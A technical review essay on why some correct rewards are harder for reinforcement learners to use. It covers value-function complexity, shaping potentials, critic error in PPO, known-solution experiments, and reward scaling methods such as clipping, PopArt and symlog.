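*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with a puzzle on a string of n bits. Each action flips the bits at two positions, and the reward is 1 whenever every bit is 0. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute both the reward and the effect of each action, using a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n.

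The optimal values are harder to compute. Every action changes the number of ones by an even amount, so the learner can reach the rewarded string only if that number is even at the start. Anything that computes the value function must therefore also determine whether the string has an even number of ones. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can do this.

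Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broad family of tasks in which part of the state points to one bit of a string, and the agent either flips that bit or lets the pointer move on. The gap between simple rules and complicated values holds for every target string and every order in which the pointer visits the bits. With high probability, it also holds when a randomly drawn condition determines whether a flip takes effect.

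The complexity comes from this particular reward as much as from the task. In the bit puzzle, the values are hard to find, but the best action is easy. The agent flips any two ones, and once none are left, it picks the same position twice so that nothing changes. Suppose the designer gives −1 for departing from this rule and 0 otherwise, with no penalty when exactly one bit is 1, since the puzzle is then unsolvable. Any policy that is optimal for this penalty is also optimal for the original reward. The optimal value under this penalty is 0 for every string, which any critic can represent. As with the corridor's wrong-step penalty, the designer has to know the right actions in advance.

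Zhu and colleagues also trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to predict the dynamics, the reward and the optimal action values for five simulated robots. On every robot, the error relative to the size of the target was much larger for the action values than for the dynamics or the reward. The "optimal" values were estimates from a trained agent, which may account for some of the error. Each robot had only one reward, so the test does not compare how hard different rewards are to fit.

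### Rewards that a compressed representation misses

Some methods learn a representation of the environment before they receive any reward, and later use it to estimate values for whatever reward a user supplies. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses one of these, forward–backward representation learning. This method summarises a reward as d numbers, each a weighted sum of the rewards for all state–action pairs, and predicts values from them.

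If d is smaller than the number of state–action pairs, some non-zero reward produces a list of zeros, and the method predicts a value of zero for every action. The optimal values for that reward cannot all be zero, because the Bellman equation would then make the reward zero too. The forty-cell corridor has 80 state–action pairs, so a representation with 16 numbers produces all zeros for every reward in a space of at least 64 dimensions.

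Zheng and colleagues state that the error can be arbitrarily large, but this is only because rewards can be scaled without limit. Multiplying a missed reward by 1,000 multiplies the true values by 1,000 while the prediction stays at zero, so the relative error is 100% either way. If rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, no error could exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the corridor. The representation would still miss some rewards entirely.

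Missing a reward does not always harm the policy. If a reward consists only of a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every action in state s has the same optimal value, −Φ(s). Predicting zero for every action gets the values wrong but does not make the policy worse, because all the actions are equally good. In the corridor, these rewards span 40 of the 80 dimensions. The proof does not identify which rewards a trained representation will miss, so a user cannot tell from it whether the reward for a real task is among them.

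### How a potential changes approximation error

In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for how shaping changes the error of a compressed representation. They fix one policy and split each action's advantage into two parts. The immediate part is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward in that state, and the learner computes it exactly. The delayed part covers everything afterwards, and the learner approximates it with k features that depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward.

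Shaping does not change the true advantages, but it does change how much of each advantage falls in the immediate part. With a potential Φ, the squared error of the approximated advantages is

E(Φ) = γ² ‖(I − Π) C T (V − Φ)‖².

Here V is the value function of the fixed policy under the original reward. T takes the expected value over next states for each action, C subtracts the policy's average over actions, and Π keeps only the part that the k features can express. The norm gives more weight to state–action pairs that the policy visits often.

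A potential's error, V − Φ, matters only if different actions lead to states with different errors and the features cannot express the difference. A potential that is 100 too high everywhere does no harm in a task that never ends. In the corridor, Φ could be too high by 1 in every cell at an even distance from the goal and too low by 1 in every cell at an odd distance. Both neighbours of a cell would then have the same error, so the errors would cancel everywhere except at the ends. But Φ could instead be wrong only in the cell eleven steps out, where it is too high by 1. With no features and a policy that steps each way half the time, each action's advantage ten steps out would then be wrong by 0.45. A potential's average error is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps.

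If Φ equals V, the error is zero for any number of features, including none, because the immediate part of the shaped reward is then the whole advantage. But finding V means evaluating the policy on the original reward, which is the problem the features were meant to solve. Even exact advantages support only one round of improvement, because the new policy has a new value function. The formula also assumes that the learner can compute the immediate part exactly. That part now includes the average potential of the next state, so computing it requires knowledge of the dynamics.

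Tang and colleagues tested approximate potentials on Taxi, a small simulated task in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. The delivery reward is non-zero for only 4 of 2,400 state–action pairs, and only 0.88% of its delayed effect, measured by squared size, falls on the 64 strongest features. Without shaping, a policy built from 280 exact features was hardly better than the starting policy, and only using all 399 features made it optimal.

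Their potentials keep the part of the reward that a few strong features can express and shift the rest into the immediate part. The table shows how learned features scored after one policy update, on a scale where 0 is the starting policy and 1 is the optimal one. Without shaping, learned features scored about 0.

| Strong features kept by the potential | Potential built from exact features | Potential built from learned features |
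|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.466 | 0.246 |
| 16 | 0.407 | 0.169 |
| 64 | 0.396 | 0.107 |

Both kinds of potential used the exact dynamics. When Tang and colleagues instead estimated the dynamics from recorded experience, 30,000 transitions gave no improvement. A million transitions gave the same 0.246 for four features, but they covered almost every state–action pair, so the gain in this test required nearly complete knowledge of the environment.

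### From critic error to policy error

In an actor–critic method where the actor uses a single temporal-difference error as its advantage estimate, a critic with error e adds an error of γCTe to the expected advantages. The shaping formula gives the same expression when there are no features and the critic replaces the potential.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyze how critic error affects the policy in PPO, a widely used actor–critic method that clips its updates to keep them small. PPO usually estimates advantages by summing temporal-difference errors, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. At λ = 0, it uses a single error and relies heavily on the critic's estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, it uses the whole observed return, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

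Their theorem bounds the average squared size of the true policy gradient during training. Part of the bound shrinks with more updates, while other parts come from noise, reused data and clipping. The critic's squared error enters with a weight proportional to c², where, for episodes of H steps,

c = γ(1 − λ)(1 + γλ + … + (γλ)^(H−2)).

For γ = 0.9 and long episodes, c² is 0.81 at λ = 0, about 0.10 at λ = 0.95, and 0 at λ = 1. A critic that learns slowly relative to the actor also amplifies the other errors in the bound, except at λ = 1. But a high λ usually makes advantage estimates noisier.

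The theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true values of every policy it evaluates. It therefore accounts for the critic's lag behind a changing policy but not for approximation error. Approximation error would distort the advantages in the same way, but more training would not remove it. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the gradient is also small for a softmax policy that strongly favours the wrong actions.

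In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) calculates exactly where a biased critic leads the actor in one simple control problem. The agent observes and controls one quantity, which is constantly disturbed by a second quantity that the agent cannot see. Its policy has one adjustable number, the gain, which sets how strongly it reacts. With the best gain, 1.649, the policy performs only 10.4% worse than an ideal controller.

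The critic can represent functions of the right shape, but it attributes the effects of the hidden quantity to the visible one. At the best gain, it estimates the curvature of the value function as 16.7, when it is actually 1.11. The actor's average update then pushes the gain upward and falls to zero only when the gain is 24.79, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best gain. All six runs that Gözel started at the best gain moved away from it, reaching a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

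In this problem the reward is correct and a good policy is available, so the loss comes from the critic's bias. In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, giving the agent a memory of past observations did not help, but having it look further ahead before relying on the critic did, which agrees with the role of λ in the analysis of PPO. This change to the learner fixed the problem without changing the reward.

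### What the bounds leave open for large networks

Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO. Their theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true values, that the critic's loss is locally convex, and that every relevant action has at least some minimum probability. Unless a tighter limit is available, one term in the bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and if the least likely one has a probability of one in a million, this factor is 10¹².

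The circuit result does not apply directly to neural networks either. The circuit's gates compute only AND, OR and NOT, whereas a unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and can compare the sum with a threshold. A network with one hidden layer of n such units can compute whether n bits contain an even number of ones. Training may not find a function even if the network can represent it, but the proof by Zhu and colleagues does not address training.

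The results on compressed representations apply when the features stay the same for every reward. A large network trained on a particular reward can change its features to suit that reward, and neither Zheng and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues bound how well it will do so.

Upper bounds on regret also cannot show which of two correct rewards will be learned faster. The reward with the larger bound may be learned faster, because either bound may be far above the actual regret. The proofs show what can go wrong with a correct reward, but predicting how quickly a given network will learn from it takes an experiment.

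## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Most reinforcement-learning experiments use tasks that nobody has solved exactly, which makes it hard to separate the causes of slow learning. Some researchers have instead used tasks whose best policy they could compute in advance, so that they could remove one difficulty at a time.

### Ten million random rewards

Sowerby and colleagues used a small textbook grid in which the agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. Each move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. They generated about ten million reward assignments, each giving every state a random reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000 of these assignments, or 0.05%, were correct.

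The experiment then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on the correct rewards and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The number of steps on which the learner preferred the right action varied widely across these rewards. The learner stored its values in a table, so this variation is evidence about learning speed, not about how well a reward suits a neural network.

To explain the spread, Sowerby and colleagues introduced the subjective discount. Q-learning converges faster when the discount factor γ is small. They treat γ as part of the task, so the designer cannot lower it but can choose a reward for which the target policy would still be optimal if γ were lower. The subjective discount of a reward is the smallest value γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to γ.

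Suppose the corridor has a side exit ten steps from the goal, and taking it gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. Walking to the goal from there has a discounted value of γ⁹, which exceeds 0.3 only if γ is above 0.875, so the subjective discount is 0.875. Cutting the exit's reward to 0.01 lowers the subjective discount to 0.60. A learner could then discount future rewards much more heavily and still choose correctly.

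In the grid, agents usually learned quickly from rewards with a low subjective discount, although the correlation was imperfect. The best random rewards had subjective discounts of around 0.55. To get lower discounts, Sowerby and colleagues designed rewards with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. This works because the values of a fixed target policy are weighted sums of the rewards. The program requires the target action in every state to have a value at least δ higher than every alternative, both at the real discount factor and at a chosen smaller one. It maximises δ while keeping all rewards between −1 and 1.

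This pushed the subjective discount in the grid down to almost zero. The designed reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in the textbook. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the right action 88,364 times with the designed reward and 83,666 times with the textbook one, so wrong preferences fell by 29%. When Sowerby and colleagues designed a series of rewards with different subjective discounts, learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not the lowest. They suggest, but did not test, that planning over a shorter horizon acts as a kind of regularisation.

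### Action gaps on a chain

A second set of experiments used a 60-state chain, with the start at the left end, the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95. The table gives the action gap at the start, where it is smallest. For these designs, Sowerby and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.01 when computing the subjective discount.

| Reward | Action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 | undefined |
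| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

As they expected from these numbers, Q-learning did much better with the second and third rewards than with the first. The wider action gap was probably not the cause. Like the gap from the corridor's step penalty, it comes from a multiplier. The second reward equals 20 times the first plus shaping with a constant potential of 20 outside the goal, and the third equals 21 times the first plus the same shaping. A tabular learner that starts at zero and uses its entries only to find the highest makes the same choices whatever the multiplier, so the speed-up must come from the potential, which makes untried actions look attractive.

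The subjective discount does not explain the result either. Walking right is the best policy under all three rewards at any positive discount factor, so the subjective discounts of all three would be close to zero without the 0.01 threshold.

Later reward designs on the same chain differ by more than scale and shaping. Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for ordinary states, and learning was slower than with no subgoals. Learning was faster with a profile designed by the linear program, in which rewards rise toward the goal.

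They also tried fully dense rewards, which give each state a separate number. The program's version has a jagged profile and a subjective discount of 0.2128. All its intermediate rewards are negative, which stops the learner from collecting them forever instead of going to the goal. A second dense reward, chosen to have an action gap near zero, did much worse. This is better evidence that small gaps slow a table learner down, though it comes from one hand-picked reward.

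A follow-up, *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022), reported fast learning with several table-based and deep learners. Its rewards guarantee a policy that is Pareto-optimal in reaching good states quickly and reliably and avoiding bad ones, meaning that no other policy does better on one of these counts without doing worse on another. Many policies can meet that standard, so learning speed may differ between such rewards partly because the agent is learning to do different things.

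### Teaching a network the exact values

A deep reinforcement learning agent has to explore, estimate its own targets and fit a network to them, all at the same time. *In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal* (Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) removed the first two tasks by computing exact values and training a network on them.

Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and collects up to five randomly placed fruits. The grid has 1,386,375 possible states, which is small enough to solve exactly but far more than the network saw. The network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and trained on 1,000 random states for 500 passes. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value, and its score was the number of turns it took to collect every fruit. Laroche and van Seijen compared four targets:

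| Target | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Turns | Minus the smallest number of turns needed to collect all the fruits |
| Return | The discounted return from collecting the fruits in the best order |
| Sum | γ raised to the distance of each fruit, added up over all fruits |
| Vector | The same terms as in the sum, with a separate output for each cell |

The first two targets depend on the best order in which to visit the fruits, while the last two treat each fruit as if it were the only one. With 1,000 training states, the number of turns was the hardest target to learn, followed by the return, the sum, and the vector. The results section reports a tenfold gain from decomposing the task, which is a safer figure than the differences of several orders of magnitude reported in the abstract.

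Even when learned perfectly, the easier targets lead to a worse policy. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which reported an earlier version of the experiment, explains why with an agent that has fruit immediately to its north, east and west and a wall to its south. Walking into the wall keeps all three fruits close and is worth 3γ². Collecting one fruit moves the agent away from the other two and is worth γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 the values are 2.43 and 2.36, so an agent that plans for each fruit separately walks into the wall forever. At γ = 0.4 they are 0.48 and 0.53, so it collects the fruit.

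The rewards in Laroche and van Seijen's study therefore differ in correctness as well as learnability. The study shows that a learner with limited data can do better with an easy target whose best policy is slightly wrong than with a hard target whose best policy is right. With unlimited samples, the turns and return targets both beat the best score possible with the sum. The network could represent the harder values but could not infer them from 1,000 examples. Part of the difference may also come from the size of the targets, since a count of turns can be much larger than a discounted return from five fruits, and all the networks used the same default training settings.

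Networks trained on the return or the sum learned fastest with a discount factor γ of around 0.7 or 0.8 and did worse at lower and higher values. Laroche and van Seijen attribute this to shrinking action gaps. If a single fruit is six steps away, the agent has to tell a value of γ⁵ in the nearer cell from γ⁷ in the farther one, a difference of 0.002 at γ = 0.3, 0.104 at γ = 0.75 and 0.019 at γ = 0.99. For a fruit three or four steps away, which is typical of a 5 × 5 grid, the difference is largest at γ = 0.71 and γ = 0.77 respectively. These values roughly match the best discount factors in the experiment, even though its states contain several fruits.

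A value function can be hard to fit even when the reward is very simple and the targets are exact. In one toy task from *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022), the reward equals the state, but the optimal values are complicated. A network with four layers of 400 units underfitted those values when trained on them directly, and it still underfitted them when the depth was increased to twelve layers.

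### A solved trading game

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO in a financial game with a known solution. A broker takes orders from clients and trades in an open market to control the resulting inventory. One client has private information about where the price is going, while the others trade at random. Cartea, Jaimungal and Sánchez-Betancourt had already derived the broker's best trading speed in every state.

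Wong and Campajola divided the game into 5,000 steps, derived a reward for each step from the broker's overall payoff, and confirmed that the division introduced only tiny errors. Trading speeds could range from −100 to 100. When they removed the random clients, PPO with an ordinary feedforward network came fairly close to the best policy, with a root-mean-square error of 5.5 units. With the random clients, the error was 20.4 units and the average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the best policy.

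One possible cause of PPO's failure was that the actor could not represent the right actions. To test this, a network of the same shape was trained directly on the correct trading speeds. Its error was 2.3 units on new examples and 2.1 when it controlled the broker itself. The test did not include random clients, so it does not exactly match the case in which PPO failed. However, the best speed is a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights that change over time, and random clients add only one term to it. A network that can learn the sum without that term can probably learn it with the term.

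They then changed one part of the training at a time, using five runs for each version. The table shows the average payoff and the critic's explained variance. *Le Critique* (2026), on training language models with critics, defines this measure as

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − predicted return) / Var(return).

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the critic does no better than predicting the same number everywhere.

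| Training reward or input | Payoff | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | −5.75 ± 4.82 | 0.93 |
| Correct reward × 100 | −34.99 ± 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Without a small correction for the step length | −4.27 ± 5.59 | 0.79 |
| Without the market price as an input | −6.84 ± 7.79 | 0.84 |

Multiplying the reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29.2 on average. A network's training settings suit targets of a certain size, and these targets were much larger. The critic also became much worse, though this alone does not prove that it caused the drop in payoff. In the other two versions, explained variance fell without a consistent change in payoff.

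The critic trained on the correct reward scores well on this measure, so Wong and Campajola tested whether it could also compare actions. At 120 test states, they compared a speed 10 units above the trained policy's choice with one 10 units below it. They simulated each option 32 times with the same random events to find out which led to the higher return, then checked whether the critic's prediction favoured the same one. It did in 51.7% of the comparisons. In the 71 comparisons where the simulations showed a clear difference, the critic was right 49.3% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true accuracy could be around 60%, but even that would be poor for a critic with an explained variance of 0.93.

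### Why a critic can predict returns and still misrank actions

Explained variance mostly measures how well a critic distinguishes good states from bad ones across the whole task. But choosing an action requires distinguishing between the few states one step away, which usually have very similar values.

A critic's explained variance can be a poor guide to how well it ranks actions. Suppose the learner in the corridor visits all forty cells equally often and always walks straight to the goal. The critic that stores one average value for each block of five cells then has an explained variance of 0.96, but in 25 of the forty cells it gives stepping forward and stepping back the same value. A critic that predicts a tenth of the true value everywhere has an explained variance of only 0.19, yet it ranks the two actions correctly in every cell.

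When a learner ranks actions, the size of their values matters less than the difference between them. According to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a learner trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the two best actions, and an average state value of about 15. To be sure of ranking two actions that far apart correctly, it has to estimate both values to within 0.02, or about 0.13% of the average state value. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language-model training method that uses the difference between two critic predictions as its advantage. The sign of that difference is reliable only if both predictions are accurate.

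Short time steps make the problem worse. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves that, in smoothly changing environments, the effect of a single action on the return shrinks in proportion to the length of a step. The value of the state stays about the same size, so an error of fixed size eventually exceeds the differences between actions and obscures their ranking. In the paper's experiments, two standard deep learning algorithms that estimate action values collapsed when the steps became small.

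They did not consider PPO, but its critic has the same difficulty in the trading game. Each of the 5,000 steps lasts 0.0002 units of time, so two speeds 20 units apart leave the broker with inventories that differ by only 0.004. The critic has to distinguish the values of these two nearly identical states. The game's parameters imply that one step at a speed 20 units away from the best lowers the payoff by about 0.0001 if the broker trades perfectly afterwards, whereas the payoff of a whole episode under the trained policies averaged about −6. A small error in the critic can easily hide such a difference, and small errors repeated over thousands of steps add up to a bad policy.

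Wong and Campajola also trained with γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, which gave these errors a lot of influence. With these settings and 5,000 steps, the factor c in the PPO analysis by Su and colleagues is almost exactly 1, so critic errors enter the bound with nearly full weight.

Training can also flatten the critic's predictions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared PPO critics with the true values in FrozenLake, a maze game in which the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. As they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother across the maze and less accurate. One contributing factor they identify is that PPO often gives every state in an episode the same target, the final outcome R. If the critic predicts v at each step, and v̄ is its average prediction over the episode, then

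average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)².

The last term penalises any difference between predictions within the same episode, which could delay learning about the differences between neighbouring states. The true values still minimise the loss when averaged over enough episodes, so the penalty does not favour a flat critic in the long run. This explanation fits the trading game only loosely, because rewards there arrive at every step and the targets vary.

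### Shaping with the exact solution

Because Wong and Campajola knew the optimal values, they could use them as a shaping potential. In the corridor, the shaped reward immediately reflects how much each mistake reduces the return. In the trading game it does so only on average, because random changes in order flow and in the private signal also move the potential from step to step. The expected shaped reward for a step is a negative factor times the squared distance from the best speed.

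The experiment compared five pairs of policies. Both policies in a pair started from the same weights, but only one was trained with shaping. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. This result is too imprecise to show that shaping is useless. The unshaped policies fell about 6 or 7 short of the best payoff, so the interval includes an effect large enough to close that gap. The result does show that shaping did not reliably help this learner, even with perfect knowledge of the optimal values.

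Noise is one plausible reason, as shaping increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. Another is that the critic estimates the values of the current policy. Under the shaped reward, the best policy has a value of zero in every state, but a poor policy has a negative value equal in size to how far its expected return from that state falls short of the best policy's. The critic still has to learn how that shortfall varies between states.

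Starting from a good policy did not make learning easy either. In a separate experiment, Wong and Campajola halved the broker's trading costs and used PPO to adjust the old solution. All five runs improved on it, but on average they closed only 2.22% of the gap to the new best policy.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run the most direct test of whether some correct rewards are easier for a network to learn from than others, although several come close. The test would compute the exact values for many rewards with the same optimal policy, then train the same network on each set of values in turn. Any differences in the results could not come from exploration, from targets the network produced itself, or from differences in the best policy.

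An experiment in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a clean comparison. It used a chain of 50 states in which stepping left is the best action in every state, whatever the discount factor. The learner updated every state and action in each sweep, so it did not need to explore. Its features grouped neighbouring states but overlapped so that they could still represent any value function.

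The learner found the best policy at every discount factor when it used a table. It failed with grouped states when the discount factor was below a threshold, which was higher for wider groups. The failure persisted after 100,000 sweeps. Multiplying the rewards by 100 changed little, unlike in the trading game. Adding 100 to all the values also changed little. The best policy, the data and the features stayed the same, so the shape of the value function must have made the difference. But the experiment varied the discount factor rather than the reward, and the learner was linear rather than a network and computed its targets from its own estimates.

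Tang and colleagues varied the reward by applying different potentials to the same taxi task. Shaping gave almost no improvement when they used all 399 learned features, so they conclude that the gain with fewer features came from leaving out unreliable ones, not from shaping alone. However, their features are fixed, unlike a network's. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on near-optimal values, but with only one reward per robot.

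The fruit grid would suit the missing experiment because a computer can solve it exactly and a small network cannot memorise it. Researchers could keep the discounted-return objective, shape the reward with many different potentials, and add correct rewards that shaping cannot produce. They would need to rescale all the targets to the same average and spread, since otherwise they would mostly measure the effect of reward size. They would also need to score the network on how often it ranks the best action first, because explained variance can hide the errors that matter. Training ordinary learners on the same rewards would then show whether the easiest rewards to fit are also the fastest to learn from.

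## Benchmark experiments on the size and density of rewards

Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it made PPO much worse at the trading game. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem for over a decade, mostly on Atari games and simulated robots. They have also used these benchmarks to test whether learners do better when informative rewards arrive more often. Most of the studies report only scores, because nobody knows the exact values in these tasks. Scores show whether a change helped the learner, but not whether it helped the critic.

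### How reward size affects a network

Larger rewards produce larger temporal-difference errors and gradients. The network's output weights must also grow to predict larger values. The gradient for an earlier layer is proportional to both the error and the output weights, so it grows with the square of the reward. As van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. Multiplying the corridor's goal reward by 1,000 would eventually make those updates a million times larger, and a step size chosen for the original reward would be far too big.

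Adam, a widely used optimiser, removes much of this effect by dividing each gradient by a running measure of its size. But each weight then moves by roughly the same small amount per update, however large the error is. If the step size is 0.0001 and only the constant term in the output can change, raising a prediction from 0 to 1 takes about 10,000 updates, and raising it to 1,000 takes 10 million. A real network adjusts many weights, so it needs fewer updates, but large values still take longer to reach than small ones.

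Very small rewards can be lost in the noise of an untrained network's value estimates, which typically vary by about 0.01 (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021, *Return-based Scaling*). Thirty steps from the goal, the corridor's action gap is already only 0.009. Dividing the goal reward by 100 would put every gap in the corridor below the noise. Adam also adds a small constant to its divisor, so it stops compensating for small rewards once the gradients are smaller than that constant.

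Reward size also matters when the learner has a second objective. Many actor–critic methods encourage exploration by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Ten steps from the goal, the action gap is 0.074. With a bonus weight of 0.01 and later values held fixed, the best policy there steps toward the goal with probability 0.999. If the reward is ten times smaller, that probability drops to 0.68. Multiplying the reward by a constant while the bonus weight stays fixed therefore changes even the policy that a perfect learner would settle on.

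If the actor and critic share layers, training usually adds their losses. The critic's squared error grows with the square of the reward, while the actor's loss grows at most in proportion to it. Large rewards can therefore make the critic's loss dominate updates to the shared layers, and small rewards can leave it with little effect on them.

### Clipping rewards

Atari games were an early test of how reward size affects learning, because their scores differ so much. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues note in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) that the highest possible return is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. DQN, an agent from 2015 that combined Q-learning with a neural network, had to play many of these games with the same settings, so its designers clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1.

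Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where rewards never leave that range. But in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, and after clipping it counts the same as eating a pellet. The learner then maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

Clipping can make a correct reward incorrect. Suppose the corridor's goal gives a reward of 1,000, and a side exit ten steps from the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. At the exit, continuing to the goal has a discounted value of 387, so the agent should continue. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1. Continuing is then worth only 0.387, compared with 1 for leaving, so the best policy is to leave.

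Despite this flaw, clipping works well on Atari. Schaul and colleagues note that it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. But on an agent with one value output, it gave a clearly higher mean score than the other scaling methods they compared. They explain that collecting as many rewards as possible happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

An incorrect reward can work better than a correct one for a particular learner, as van Hasselt and colleagues found in the game Time Pilot. Their agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at everything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to planning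 about a dozen seconds ahead.

### Rescaling the critic's targets

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, leaves the reward alone and normalises what the critic has to predict. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Changing μ and σ would normally shift every prediction, so PopArt also rewrites the output weights w and constant term b:

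w_new = (σ/σ_new) w,  b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

The network's predictions in the original units then stay exactly the same.

A small regression test shows why both steps matter. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into integers, but one example in every thousand had a target of 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a small step size to cope with these large targets, and the network hardly improved between them. Normalising the targets allowed a step size about ten times larger, but without the correction to the output layer, each large target disturbed the predictions for ordinary examples. PopArt, which combines both steps, kept the larger step size and avoided most of this disturbance.

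Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three versions of a DQN-style agent on 57 Atari games. They measured the median size of the gradient in each game. The range covering 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipped rewards, and less than two with PopArt. With raw rewards, no single step size could have suited all the games.

PopArt matched or beat clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score favoured PopArt by 0.4 percentage points, and the mean difference by 34, because scores on a few games rose dramatically. Unlike clipping, PopArt preserves the optimal policy for the game's real score. The Atari experiments measured gradients and scores, so they do not show how much more accurate the critic became.

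The benefit was larger when a single agent learned all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent with PopArt reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with raw rewards. Without PopArt, it barely reached 60% with clipped rewards and stayed near zero with raw ones. Giving each game its own value output without normalising the targets did not account for the gain.

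Schaul and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence about critics. They divide each temporal-difference error by a number σ, with

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) · E[G²],

where γ counts as zero on the step that ends an episode. The second term matters in the corridor. Under the step penalty, every reward is −1, so the variance of the rewards is zero and cannot serve as a divisor. For a learner that always walks the whole corridor, the formula gives a σ of 0.16 under the goal reward and 1.14 under the step penalty. The ratio is about 7, not far from the multiplier of 9 that separates the two rewards once shaping is set aside.

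Schaul and colleagues tested scaling on an agent with either one value output or ten. The ten outputs paired each of five discount factors with clipped and raw rewards, and their losses differed by a factor of about 100 across discount factors alone. Scaling made all ten outputs more accurate and raised the agent's score substantially. With one output, scaling made no meaningful difference to the score, probably because the Adam optimizer was already compensating. Reward size therefore seems to do the most harm when several objectives compete for the same network, though the experiment ran each game only once.

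Adaptive scaling can cause problems. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at a million points, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's recent averages jumped after these resets, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues used slower statistics, calculated from everything the agent had seen, and these stayed stable.

### Mixed results on simulated robots

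Evidence from simulated robots is less consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of multiplying the rewards for DDPG, an actor–critic method for continuous actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effects of other multipliers varied between tasks. Layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, also changed these effects, and Henderson and colleagues take this as a sign that they come from deep networks and gradient-based training.

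*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that rescaling the reward did not improve DDPG on HalfCheetah or Hopper, a one-legged robot. The two results are compatible if the original rewards already suited the default settings, because a bad multiplier could then hurt performance even if no multiplier improved it.

Henderson and colleagues also showed that small differences in such tests mean little. They ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Their reward tests also used five runs per setting, so a modest difference between two multipliers could be due to chance, though a complete failure to learn is hard to attribute to chance. Both studies left the optimal policy unchanged and measured only scores.

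### Compressed targets and classification

Another remedy is to compress large values more than small ones. By 2021 this had become the dominant way to handle raw Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A later version, used in the DreamerV3 agent, applies the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

The compression function hardly changes values near zero but turns 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. The critic learns to predict the compressed value, and the inverse function converts the prediction back.

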